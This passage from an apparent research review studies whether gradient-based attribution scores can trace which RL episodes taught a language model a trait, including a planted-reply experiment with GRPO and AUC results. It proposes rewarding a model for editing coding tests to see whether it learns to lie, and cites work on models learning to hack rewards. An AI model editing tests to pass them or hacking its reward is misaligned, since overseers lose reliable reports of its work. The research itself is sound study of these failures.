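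The detoxification experiment tested whether filtering speeds up the removal of an unwanted trait. The model had learned to produce toxic text before reinforcement learning began, and the reward discouraged it throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the scores find the episodes from which a model learns a trait. Liu and colleagues did check that the model had not become less toxic by writing worse text. At the same toxicity, RINSE's text was at least as fluent as standard PPO's and no more repetitive.

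### Planting the cause of a trait

A better test would create a trait with a known cause. The experimenters would give extra reward to some episodes that show a rare behavior, then train until the behavior becomes common. They would score all the episodes without using the record of which ones got extra reward. They would then remove the highest-scored episodes, retrain, and check whether the trait weakened.

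Nautiyal ran much of this test with GRPO, using the made-up word "frobnitz" and the planted reply "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a randomly chosen half of the responses could earn a bonus if they contained the reply. Some responses therefore contained the reply without earning the bonus, which helps separate the responses that caused the trait from those that only showed it.

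Retraining confirmed that the boosted responses mattered in a closely related setup, where the bonus lasted throughout training. Retraining without them lowered the rate of the planted reply on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the rate. The 15-point drop amounts to only three prompts, but this difference appeared in all three runs. The supervised examples before GRPO had also taught the link, so in one run the model still gave the planted reply about 65 percent of the time without the boosted responses.

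The attribution scores did much worse than this known answer. Nautiyal first ranked responses using one gradient for each training step. Of the top-ranked responses, 38 to 42 percent had received the bonus, versus about 9 percent expected by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, which ignores the behavior, did about as well. GRPO needs differences in reward within a group for a learning signal, and the bonus created them, so steps with boosted responses tended to have large gradients. Among steps with nonzero gradients, every method performed close to chance.

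Gradients for individual responses, as mentioned earlier, gave no stable answer either. The table gives the AUC for picking out responses with the planted reply from others in the same group, after adjusting for how likely the model found each text. Chance is 0.5:

| Run | Match with the behavior's gradient | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

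When the second model generated a fresh batch of responses, the 0.62 fell to 0.53. A study that reported only the first batch from the second run would have appeared successful.

This is evidence against using simple gradient scores to trace traits, but it comes from one planted word in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The study didn't test RL-IF, which follows effects into later rounds. It also retrained without the responses known to have received the bonus, so the last step of the test, retraining without the responses that the scores picked out, remains undone.

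### What a fuller test would need

The planted cause should not look like the trait. Searching for "QZXBT" among responses with high advantages would find most of the boosted responses containing the word, as Nautiyal acknowledges. Researchers could run a harder experiment by rewarding a model for editing the tests in coding tasks, then measuring whether it lies in ordinary conversation. A text search for lies would not find the responsible episodes, so an attribution method that found them would be much more useful.

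On-policy training also limits which episodes an experiment can remove. Suppose the scores select 50 episodes spread over rounds 3 to 20. Once the experimenters remove the ones in round 3 and the changed policy generates new data, the selected episodes from later rounds no longer exist. Fixed-rollout replay avoids this problem but leaves out the removal's effect on later sampling. A cleaner design would plant every boosted episode in a single round with a large batch, remove the selected ones, and let all later rounds run normally.

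Each set of retraining runs should then leave out a different group of episodes, all groups being the same size: the top choices of each attribution method, the planted episodes, and random episodes with similar rewards and gradient sizes. Removing the planted episodes shows how large an effect a perfect method could achieve. The trait may still survive, because other episodes can teach it too. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that filtering out the episodes flagged by an imperfect monitor can fail to stop a model from learning to hack its reward.

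The test would need many more than three runs. Nautiyal's three models, trained under identical settings, gave the planted reply to 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. By the earlier formula, 18 pairs of independent runs are needed for a 20-point effect to equal two standard errors. Each method tested adds 18 retrainings, which is feasible for a small model.
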